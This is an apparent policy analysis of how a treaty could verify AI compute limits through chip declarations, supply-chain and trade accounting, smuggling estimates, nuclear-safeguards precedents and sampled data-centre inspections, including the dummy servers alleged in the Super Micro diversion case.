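The EU collects the most information about data center buildings. Its Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand, enough for about 500 H100s, to report their energy use, water use, floor area and other measures every year. But operators do not have to report the number or model of accelerators, and sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

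Model developers report separately under the EU AI Act. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. The provider's technical documentation must also cover training computation, training time and energy use. These duties do not require an inventory of the provider's chips. They apply to models that reach the EU market, so a developer that kept a model for its own use elsewhere might have nothing to report.

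In the United States, the rescinded order of 2023 also required reports from developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same initial threshold. The state later adopted SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. The law is about how companies manage risk, and it doesn't require them to declare their chips, sites or power supply.

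The closest match to a chip declaration is the American Data Center Validated End-User program. It is voluntary and authorizes exports of advanced computing technology to preapproved operators, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The rules issued in 2024 require inventory logs and reports twice a year. Operators that don't apply don't have to report anything under the program, and it doesn't cover chips inside the United States or chips that China makes for itself. A wider American program does not look imminent, since the Commerce Department withdrew a planned rule on AI chip exports in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

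### Choices for the drafters

**The smallest site that must declare.** A cluster of 16 H100s draws about a thirtieth of the power at which the EU requires data centers to report. If clusters this small had to declare, governments would need to find and register many small owners who have never filed such a report. Scher and colleagues suggest declaring in stages instead. Sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would declare within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30, with smaller sites to follow. This would produce useful data quickly, because large sites are the easiest to check. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give a party more time to hide its smaller clusters.

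**Government-only or public data.** Publishing the declarations would let journalists and researchers look for errors, but it would also give thieves and military planners a list of targets. Under START I, the parties could transmit and handle coordinates separately from the rest of some notifications, and a classified agreement governed the exchange of exact locations and site diagrams. Under an AI agreement, governments could similarly publish national totals and share site data only with each other. Companies would still worry about commercial secrets. An analysis from Fudan University raised this concern about a planned US export rule, under which buyers of more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed American approval and had to disclose the purpose of their data center. The analysis called this largely one-way transparency. A treaty could partly address the complaint by requiring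 both sides to disclose the same things.

If military sites were fully exempt, a violator could hide its chips there. The draft treaty instead keeps sensitive sites under monitoring, but gives foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated checks. A party might declare the location, power supply and chip count of a military data center without describing the work done there. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were presumably at least as sensitive.

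A company can rent chips in another country. A US regulation already restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers outside China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The simplest rule is for the host country to declare the hardware and name the large tenants, while the tenant's home country declares what its companies rent. If one country lists 20,000 rented H100s and the other lists 5,000, they have to explain the difference. This cross-check fails if the host has not joined the agreement. Drafters must also specify which country's limit the rented chips count toward, or both countries may leave them out.

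### Is chip registration mass surveillance?

Some critics see any such register as the start of a surveillance state. They have described Plan A, a proposal for joint US-Chinese regulation of AI, with phrases like "Orwellian dystopia" and "global panopticon". The plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

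Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. He concedes that the system causes a lot of aggravation, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But he says a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people outside the business hardly notice the rules. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories, owned by bigger companies. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, since Plan A mainly covers specialized chips such as the H100, which he prices at $40,000.

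The comparison works well for large data centers. If anything, the medicine rules are more intrusive, because their database records individual patients, while a chip register would mostly list companies. The comparison is weaker for very small clusters, since a 16-chip threshold could include a gaming café or a university laboratory. It also fits registration better than the search for people who don't register. Alexander mentions that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches, and Scher and colleagues would let police investigate suspected concealment of chips. Another difference is that American pharmacies don't send their records to a rival government.

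Plan A also includes powers that go well beyond registration, such as software that would eventually let either government halt the chips' work. Someone could reasonably accept registration and reject those powers. How much registration alone intrudes on private life depends largely on the threshold. At 1,000 H100s, which would cost $40 million at Alexander's price, almost every registrant would be a company, a university or a government.

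## Check the declarations against chip production and trade

An owner who leaves chips out of a declaration can't remove them from the records of the companies that fabricated them, supplied their memory, and delivered them to a buyer. A verifier can add up these records and compare the total with what the parties declared. This tests whether a declaration is complete without the verifier having to locate the missing chips.

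### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors call such an account a material balance. For the accelerators in one country, it is:

**chips produced + imported − exported − scrapped − declared = unexplained**

The terms have to go back to the first chips within the agreement's scope, since a chip from 2022 may still work. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, except for shipments in transit.

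The same calculation works for a single company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, draws on press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted servers with the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained. The suspicion is that they went to China, but they could also have been in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia didn't check. Epoch AI says it's possible that none were diverted.

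Production is the best documented term. A chip designer knows how many accelerators it ordered and sold, but as Epoch AI notes, most designers don't disclose exact sales. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by an estimated average price, so a price estimate 5 percent too low makes the number about 5 percent too high.

Customs offices record imports and exports under broad codes for processors, memory and computers. World Trade Atlas cautions that these codes can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. A verifier would need the invoices behind the totals.

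The number of scrapped chips is the least reliable figure in the calculation, because owners throw out failed hardware without telling anyone outside the company. As with defective chips, the verifier should subtract a scrapped chip only if there is evidence that it was destroyed.

Here is the calculation for an imaginary country that makes no chips. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in each figure.

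| Term | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1 percent) |
| Exported | 50,000 | 2,500 (5 percent) |
| Scrapped | 30,000 | 6,000 (20 percent) |
| Declared | 900,000 | none, since the party states the figure |
| Unexplained | 20,000 | about 12,000 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the verifier combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares: √(10,000² + 2,500² + 6,000²) ≈ 12,000. Two standard errors either side of 20,000 give a range from about −4,000 to 44,000, so the country may have hidden no chips or enough for several large clusters. If one mistaken assumption caused all three errors to shift the estimate in the same direction, they would add up to 18,500 and the range would be wider.

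### How many chips outsiders can trace

Epoch AI's database of chip owners is the most complete public account of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

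These units, which Koopmanschap and Barten call chips, are almost certainly H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different because one TPUv7, an accelerator that Google designs, counts as about 2.3 H100s, while many older chips count as less than one.

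The H100-equivalent also has more than one definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses 8-bit speed where a chip supports it, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit speed. The two definitions give different totals for any chip whose 8-bit speed isn't exactly twice its 16-bit speed. It would be safer to keep a separate balance for each chip model and convert only at the end.

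The total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is also out of date, since it describes the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100s, shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It also estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the whole stock has grown at that rate, it will reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. This extrapolation is probably closer to the present total than the 2025 figure is.

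Epoch AI's method shows where the errors come from. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026. To divide that revenue among them, Epoch AI combined analysts' estimates with the companies' capital spending, then adjusted some shares by a percentage point or two to agree with Nvidia's statements. This is reasonable for market research, but one percentage point of 10 million chips is 100,000, and a verifier may be looking for 10,000. Even for Google's TPUs, where Epoch AI doesn't have to divide sales among several buyers, its estimate ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

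Timing is another source of error. A vendor records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may go into use weeks or months later. At the third-quarter rate, a one-month delay would leave nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents of TPUs between the seller and a working data center, and an honest operator wouldn't yet list them as installed.

One percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a day and a half at 40 percent utilization. To rule out a hidden stock of 10,000 by accounting alone, the verifier would need a total error of no more than 0.05 percent, and about half that to be reasonably confident. 10,000 is 0.02 percent of a world stock of 50 million.

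It is hard to avoid this by treating each country separately, even though 10,000 chips are 1 percent of a national stock of 1 million. The import figure for a small owner depends on how the verifier divides up everyone else's purchases. If American companies hold 1 percent fewer chips than their estimated 15 million, the missing 150,000 must be somewhere else.

These percentages describe what outsiders can do with published information. Nvidia could in principle list the serial number of every accelerator it has sold. With such lists, the verifier would face little statistical error, but there would still be missing records, false records and chips that can be traced only to a buyer who has since resold them. Accounting should therefore work much better for chips made after an agreement begins than for those that already exist.

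### Where to count along the supply chain

| Stage | Main companies | What a verifier can count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines delivered and serviced | Chips that manufacturers print on older machines |
| Logic wafers | Chiefly TSMC | Wafers and working dies for each customer | The real customer behind a front company |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped to each buyer | Stockpiles, and memory that buyers remove from other products |
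| Advanced packaging | Chiefly TSMC | Accelerators with their memory attached | Packaging at plants outside the agreement |
| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE | Serial numbers in each server, and its buyer | What the buyer does next |
| Distribution | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics | Deliveries to resellers | The final user, in most cases |
| Resale | Many small firms around the world | Invoices, where the firm cooperates | Much of the trade |

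The best place to count chip production is the bottleneck in the middle of the supply chain. ASML knows where it delivered its EUV machines, but those machines also print chips for phones and PCs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. A factory could divert a small share of the rest to AI chips without noticeably changing its total output.

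Memory and packaging are different because they serve AI almost exclusively. The same four designers took roughly 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging once a shortage in early 2025 had eased, and nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of that year. Each accelerator has several stacks of this memory beside its processor, so the supply of memory sets a ceiling:

**finished chips ≤ memory stacks available ÷ stacks per chip**

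Suppose the three memory makers deliver 40 million stacks in a year and each accelerator uses eight. Designers then can't have finished more than 5 million accelerators. If they report 4.8 million, those would use 38.4 million stacks and leave 1.6 million. The leftover stacks may be in storage or defective, but they would also be enough for 200,000 undeclared chips. The verifier can do the same calculation with packaging wafers, and the true number of finished chips can't exceed the lower of the two limits.

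The ceiling depends on how much memory a useful chip needs. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the H200, and a cheater could make more chips with less memory each. The verifier also has to know the yield, the share of units that work. An error of one percentage point in yield would change the result by about 50,000 chips in this example. Epoch AI's component model makes similar corrections for manufacturing delays, inventory and chips that designers wrote off because of export controls. Epoch AI uses the results partly as a cross-check on its own sales estimates, according to its *AI chip components documentation*.

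The current memory shortage helps the verifier. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Supplying memory for 100,000 secret accelerators would therefore probably leave another customer short, and that customer would have a reason to complain. The verifier would lose this advantage if there were a glut of memory.

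Components already in storage are harder to deal with. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new export controls closed most of that market. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 875,000 accelerators, which the owners could assemble years later. A baseline declaration that listed only finished chips would miss stored components, so parties should also declare stocks of memory and unpackaged dies.

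Buyers may also obtain memory inside other products. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by the supply-chain data company WireScreen, cites an account from the research firm SemiAnalysis of suppliers who attached restricted memory to cheap processors with weak solder so that buyers in China could remove and reuse it. If this is accurate, customs papers could list such a shipment as finished chips, and the memory would not be counted.

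### Smuggled chips

Export controls have already tested how well trade records can track accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first took indictments and news investigations, which describe the diversion or disappearance of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It then multiplied the estimated number of sellers inside China by the volume each might handle in a year. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The similar medians give the figure some support, although each range spans roughly a factor of ten and some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

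The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes that the share is between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any correction for false allegations, 300,000 detected chips would mean a true total of 375,000 if 80 percent were detected and 3 million if 10 percent were. Almost nine-tenths of the detected total comes from two cases, the indictment of several people linked to Super Micro and the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Neither case proves that all the chips reached China.

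Other estimates are similar, but they aren't fully independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, and Epoch AI closely modeled its calculation of Chinese resale on the same work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites evidence from six news outlets that adds up to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024.

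Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. The exporting and importing countries both record a shipment, so their totals should roughly match. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Importers in China have less reason to conceal the goods, since Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling chips that are under US export controls. The $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 100,000 chips at $31,000 each, the average in Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. Part of the gap could be innocent, because customs offices don't always assign a shipment to the same country when it passes through a third one.

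Trade records from a third place can show where to look. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building data centers at the time, so the rise didn't prove smuggling. That month, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Individual shipments are much harder to find than a gap in national totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for diverted chips in six months of government records and counted only those explicitly mentioned in the documents and trade data. It says its findings are almost certainly an underestimate.

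Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips. They attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners. Adding Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate brings the total to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's stock. Epoch AI's separate database of chip imports, which uses customs and production data, puts about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 in China. The two databases cover somewhat different periods, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

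If China's baseline declaration covered only lawful imports and domestic chips, it would be about 660,000 short on the median estimate, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the real shortfall was 290,000 or 1.6 million. If Chinese companies declared all their chips, they would admit to years of buying from smugglers. An amnesty for chips that owners declare by the deadline would remove one reason to hide them, though the US government might find it hard to accept.

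### Chips that China makes for itself

Foreign records cover Chinese production least well. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei's Ascend accelerators on older lithography machines because export controls have prevented it from buying EUV machines. Outsiders have to infer its output from equipment sales, imported memory and the few products they can take apart.

Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. WireScreen cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that puts the figure near 2 percent for 2025 to 2027. Both percentages put Huawei far behind, but the difference between 2 and 4 percent is 200,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million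 that Nvidia makes, so many hidden chips could fit within the uncertainty.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because so little information is public. The best upper bound available from outside China comes from its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, so a verifier with the Korean and American suppliers' records could rule out the higher estimates. This bound will loosen as Chinese companies learn to make the memory in volume. Inspectors in Chinese fabrication and packaging plants could solve this problem by counting finished chips as they leave. China would presumably ask for the same access to TSMC's plants, and Taiwan would have to agree.

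### Tracing papers and checking customers

A verifier can use sales and shipping records to trace chips that have left the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor would do this under US export controls. The auditor picks a random sample of chips, because tracing every chip would be impractical. For each chip in the sample, the auditor checks that the parties, quantities and destinations match across the export licence, the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's statement about who will use the chip and for what. The auditor then looks for the same shipment in the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading that accompanied the goods, and the receiving warehouse's inventory log.

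Several of these documents come from different companies, so a careless forger may overlook one. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as low, and they expect document checks alone to work only against actors of low or moderate sophistication. People can forge papers, and a smuggler with a shell company can produce genuine papers for a false buyer.

Resale causes a different problem, because the papers may be accurate but cover only part of the chain of sales. A server builder sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a company unknown in the United States. Under current US rules, Nvidia isn't responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller planned to divert the chips, although it can't deliberately ignore warning signs. The rules also apply to foreign resellers, but American auditors usually need the foreign government's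 help to inspect their records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit the exercise mostly to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

Before a sale, the exporter searches corporate filings for the buyer's owners and directors, looks for links to companies under restrictions, and asks whether the order makes sense for the buyer's business. Epoch AI cites a case in which a broker arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company that sells household appliances and had little obvious use for them. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff. Smugglers can avoid attention by placing smaller orders through several companies. A Chinese vendor told The New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

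Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer checks as moderately effective, but note that they can't show what happens to a chip after delivery. A buyer may pass every test and resell the chips a month later. A single check can also take a lot of work, as with Megaspeed, where C4ADS describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. Even a visit to the buyer's data center can fail if the staff put out dummy servers, as US prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

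China has no duty today to help the United States enforce its export controls, but a treaty could require each party to investigate missing chips and open its customs records. If a government is cheating, however, it can issue authentic licences and customs forms for a false transaction. The verifier should then give more weight to records that the suspected state doesn't control, such as a Korean company's memory deliveries or a third country's export data.

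Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites. The smuggling figures don't weaken the case for tracking new chips, which a verifier could follow from the factory, but they do show how many older chips have already escaped tracking.

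### What nuclear accounting can teach

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar errors for decades. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects the material balance at such a plant to be uncertain by about 1 percent, or 80 kilograms, which is ten times the 8 kilograms it treats as a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

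South Africa's declaration of its nuclear material is the closest precedent for a baseline declaration of AI chips. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of the material that autumn. The IAEA had to establish whether the inventory was complete, even though the country had been enriching uranium for more than a decade without full inspections. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

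The inspectors used years of operating records to reconstruct the past output of the pilot enrichment plant that had supplied South Africa's weapons program. They also relied on the fact that enrichment doesn't create uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment concentrates it in the product and leaves less in the waste. The amount that went into the plant therefore had to equal the total in the product, the waste and any losses. If South Africa had kept back a large amount of weapons material, the amounts should not have balanced.

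The first calculations left discrepancies, and the IAEA needed more records and measurements to resolve them. In 1993 it reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete, but acknowledged that it is difficult to verify the original inventory of a country with a large and long-running nuclear program. South Africa had destroyed many documents about the weapons but kept the production records. It also gave the inspectors wide access to sites and staff because it wanted to be believed.

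North Korea, by contrast, declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA laboratories analyzed samples from its plant and found signs that it had done so several times. The government then refused access to two sites that might have explained the discrepancy. Inspectors couldn't establish from the discrepancy how much plutonium was missing, but it gave them a reason to demand a visit.

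Accelerators are easier to account for than uranium in one way, because inspectors can count them individually, whereas some uranium is lost in a plant's pipes. They are harder to account for in other ways. South Africa's weapons material came from one plant under one government, while the world's AI chips have passed through thousands of private buyers. Chip production also leaves nothing like the depleted uranium that inspectors could measure years later. Records of memory and packaging come closest, because every finished accelerator used some of both, but only the companies that kept those records can supply them.

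States that expect to negotiate a compute limit should ask chip, memory and packaging companies now to preserve their production and delivery records. This would cost very little, and the companies would disclose nothing until an agreement required it. The records could not show where every chip is today, but they could give inspectors a list of buyers, delivery dates and last known addresses to start from, instead of only an unexplained worldwide total.

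## Visit data centers and count the chips

A verifier can learn from trade records where a chip was last delivered, but inspectors have to visit to find out whether it is still there. Counting chips is much like taking stock in a warehouse, except that the owner may be trying to deceive the inspectors.

### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose an operator declares a data center with 9,600 H100s, kept in 1,200 eight-chip servers, four to a rack, in 300 racks. Avellar and Grunewald wrote steps for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, to follow when inspecting such a site. Treaty inspectors could follow most of these steps, but some would need to be stricter because the host government might be helping the operator cheat.

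The inspectors start with the site's declaration, which gives the serial numbers and rack layout. The operator adds logs of chips arriving at the site and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The operator could file these regularly so that requesting them wouldn't reveal an upcoming visit. A visit can be useful even if the declaration is incomplete. For example, inspectors could spot a problem without serial numbers if trade records showed 10,000 chips in a building with room for only 2,000.

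At the gate, the inspectors check the people they meet against the list of names. They search the outside of the building for exits, generators and cables missing from the plan. Once the host learns which site they have chosen, no equipment should leave unless an inspector has looked at it. The inspectors then walk down every aisle with the rack map. If the map shows 300 racks and the hall contains 340, the operator has to account for the extra 40.

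The inspectors next choose which servers to check. The choice has to be random, since the host would otherwise know which racks to prepare. A random choice also assures the host that the inspectors aren't picking the racks that most interest their intelligence service. Both sides can watch someone roll ten-sided dice to pick a rack number and a position in the rack, so neither has to trust any technology to make the choice.

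A technician slides out each chosen server and opens it. The inspectors read the serial numbers on the case and the accelerators, compare them with the declaration, and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. The inspection takes the server out of service and may interrupt a training run that uses the whole hall. Developers regularly save their progress because hardware fails, so an operator who paused the run for the inspection would mostly lose time.

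The inspectors then test whether the equipment works. They disconnect a server from the network, so that a machine elsewhere can't do its work, and have it multiply large tables of numbers they brought. Eight H100s have a combined peak of about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If the server reaches only a tenth of that, it probably contains older chips. A server with eight H100s should also draw roughly 8 kilowatts during the test, while an empty case would draw nothing.

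Before leaving, the inspectors put numbered seals on the racks they have checked and install cameras at the doors and the loading bay. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they can spend their time on other racks. But repairs require breaking seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of A100 and H100 chips a year. At that rate the imaginary site would replace 43 chips a year, which would mean breaking a seal almost every week, and more often when fans or cables fail. The operator could make repairs in front of a camera and keep the replaced chips for the inspectors.

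The final report lists the serial numbers checked, any mismatches, the operator's explanations and any follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that inspectors take photographs stamped with the time and location. A rival government might not want foreign inspectors to carry cameras through its data centers. The missile treaties dealt with this by having the host's escorts take the photographs that inspectors asked for.

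### How many servers to check

Let *f* be the share of declared items that are missing or false, and *n* the number that inspectors check at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that all *n* checks find nothing wrong is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore:

**detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1 percent of the items are false, 299 checks give 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95 percent.

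| Missing or false share | Checks for 95 percent detection | Checks for 99 percent detection | Chips missing from a stock of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 44 | 100,000 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 90 | 50,000 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |

Dividing 3 by the share of items missing gives a close estimate of how many checks inspectors need for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The total number of items hardly matters unless it is small, so 299 checks can test a national stock of a million chips nearly as well as a single large site. At a small site, inspectors need fewer checks because they never check the same server twice. If 12 of the imaginary site's 1,200 servers were missing, 264 checks would give them a 95 percent chance of detection. If only one were missing, they would need to check 1,140.

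A site with 1 percent of its items missing would fail at least one of the 299 checks 95 percent of the time. That doesn't mean a site that passes them all is 95 percent likely to be honest.

The formula also assumes that each check is independent. Suppose inspectors check 304 chips by opening 38 servers and reading all eight serial numbers in each. If the operator has removed whole servers, the chips in a server are all present or all absent, so the inspectors have made only 38 independent checks. Their chance of detecting a 1 percent shortfall falls from 95 percent to 32 percent. They should therefore sample 299 servers rather than 299 chips. They should also switch on all 299 to test whether the equipment works. If they read the labels on 299 servers but switch on only 30, a site where 1 percent of the servers are dummies with perfect labels has a 74 percent chance of passing.

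Inspectors can't find undeclared chips in the building by checking items from the declaration. They also have to pick random rack positions, storerooms and crates, and check whether the operator has declared what is there. Financial auditors check inventory both ways for the same reason, from the records to the stock and from the stock to the records.

Honest operators will also fail some checks. If an operator replaced 0.45 percent of its chips over a year and forgot to update the inventory, 299 checks of individual chips would have about a 74 percent chance of finding at least one wrong serial number. The parties need to agree in advance how to handle a mismatch. It would be reasonable to give the operator a day to produce the repair record and the old chip, and to enlarge the sample if it can't.

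Choosing which sites to visit matters more than how well inspectors count. Suppose a country has 100 declared sites and cheats at one, and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. They have only a 20 percent chance of visiting the right site that year. If they have a 95 percent chance of detecting the cheating once there, their overall chance is 19 percent in one year and 47 percent over three. A good inspectorate would therefore use power and trade data to choose some sites and pick the rest at random.

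### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

A criminal case in New York involves several ways of defeating such a count. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder, Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, allegedly as a front for buyers in China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. At Epoch AI's average of $31,000 per chip for the case, that is about 16,000 chips. If they were all H100s, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under three weeks.

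The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like Super Micro's products but didn't work. They allegedly used these to deceive the company's own compliance team during an audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and repacked them. Surveillance cameras filmed this. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

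Other alleged tricks were simpler. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes claims that Chang helped control auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases. The leases suggested the buyer had enough data center space for all the servers it was ordering.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant. Singapore was also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases in November, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro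 Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

| Alleged trick | Inspection step that answers it |
|---|---|
| Servers that don't work | Switch on a random sample and run a timed calculation |
| Serial numbers moved to other machines | Examine the stickers, and compare the numbers on the case with those on the chips inside |
| A defendant posing as a law-firm assistant | Check identities against names and credentials sent in advance |
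| A friendly auditor | Let the verifier choose the inspectors, and rotate them |
| False leases | Visit the leased building and check its power supply |
| Control over what auditors see | Let dice decide which racks and crates to open |
| The same dummies at two inspections | Seal equipment after the first inspection |

If nearly every server in the warehouse was a dummy, inspectors could have discovered this by switching on two or three machines, and a larger sample of serial numbers would have helped little. A dishonest host could respond by mixing a few dummies with many working servers, and inspectors would then need the full sample.

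Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using serial numbers only as an initial screen and confirming a chip's identity by attestation, which is harder to fake than a sticker.

Smugglers can also disguise real chips. In a separate case, workers allegedly relabeled Nvidia chips with a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described them as generic computer parts, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. An inspector who only looked for Nvidia labels would have missed them. Inspectors therefore need to open some of the equipment that the host says is irrelevant.

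### Checks that don't need a visit

Inspectors are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also considered remote checks. They rated each method's effectiveness and the access it requires, based on their own judgment rather than tests.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Synthetic video or a staged hall |
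| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video or a staged hall |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers and replica chips |
| Location from signal delay | High | Not invasive | Only works on connected chips |

With **remote video**, the auditor watches through cameras installed at the site. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material with cameras housed in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. A host could now replace the live picture with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera within view of another and using cameras whose identity can be verified by a certificate stored in the hardware. They also suggest adding laser scanners around guarded equipment, so that a cheat would have to defeat two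 independent systems.

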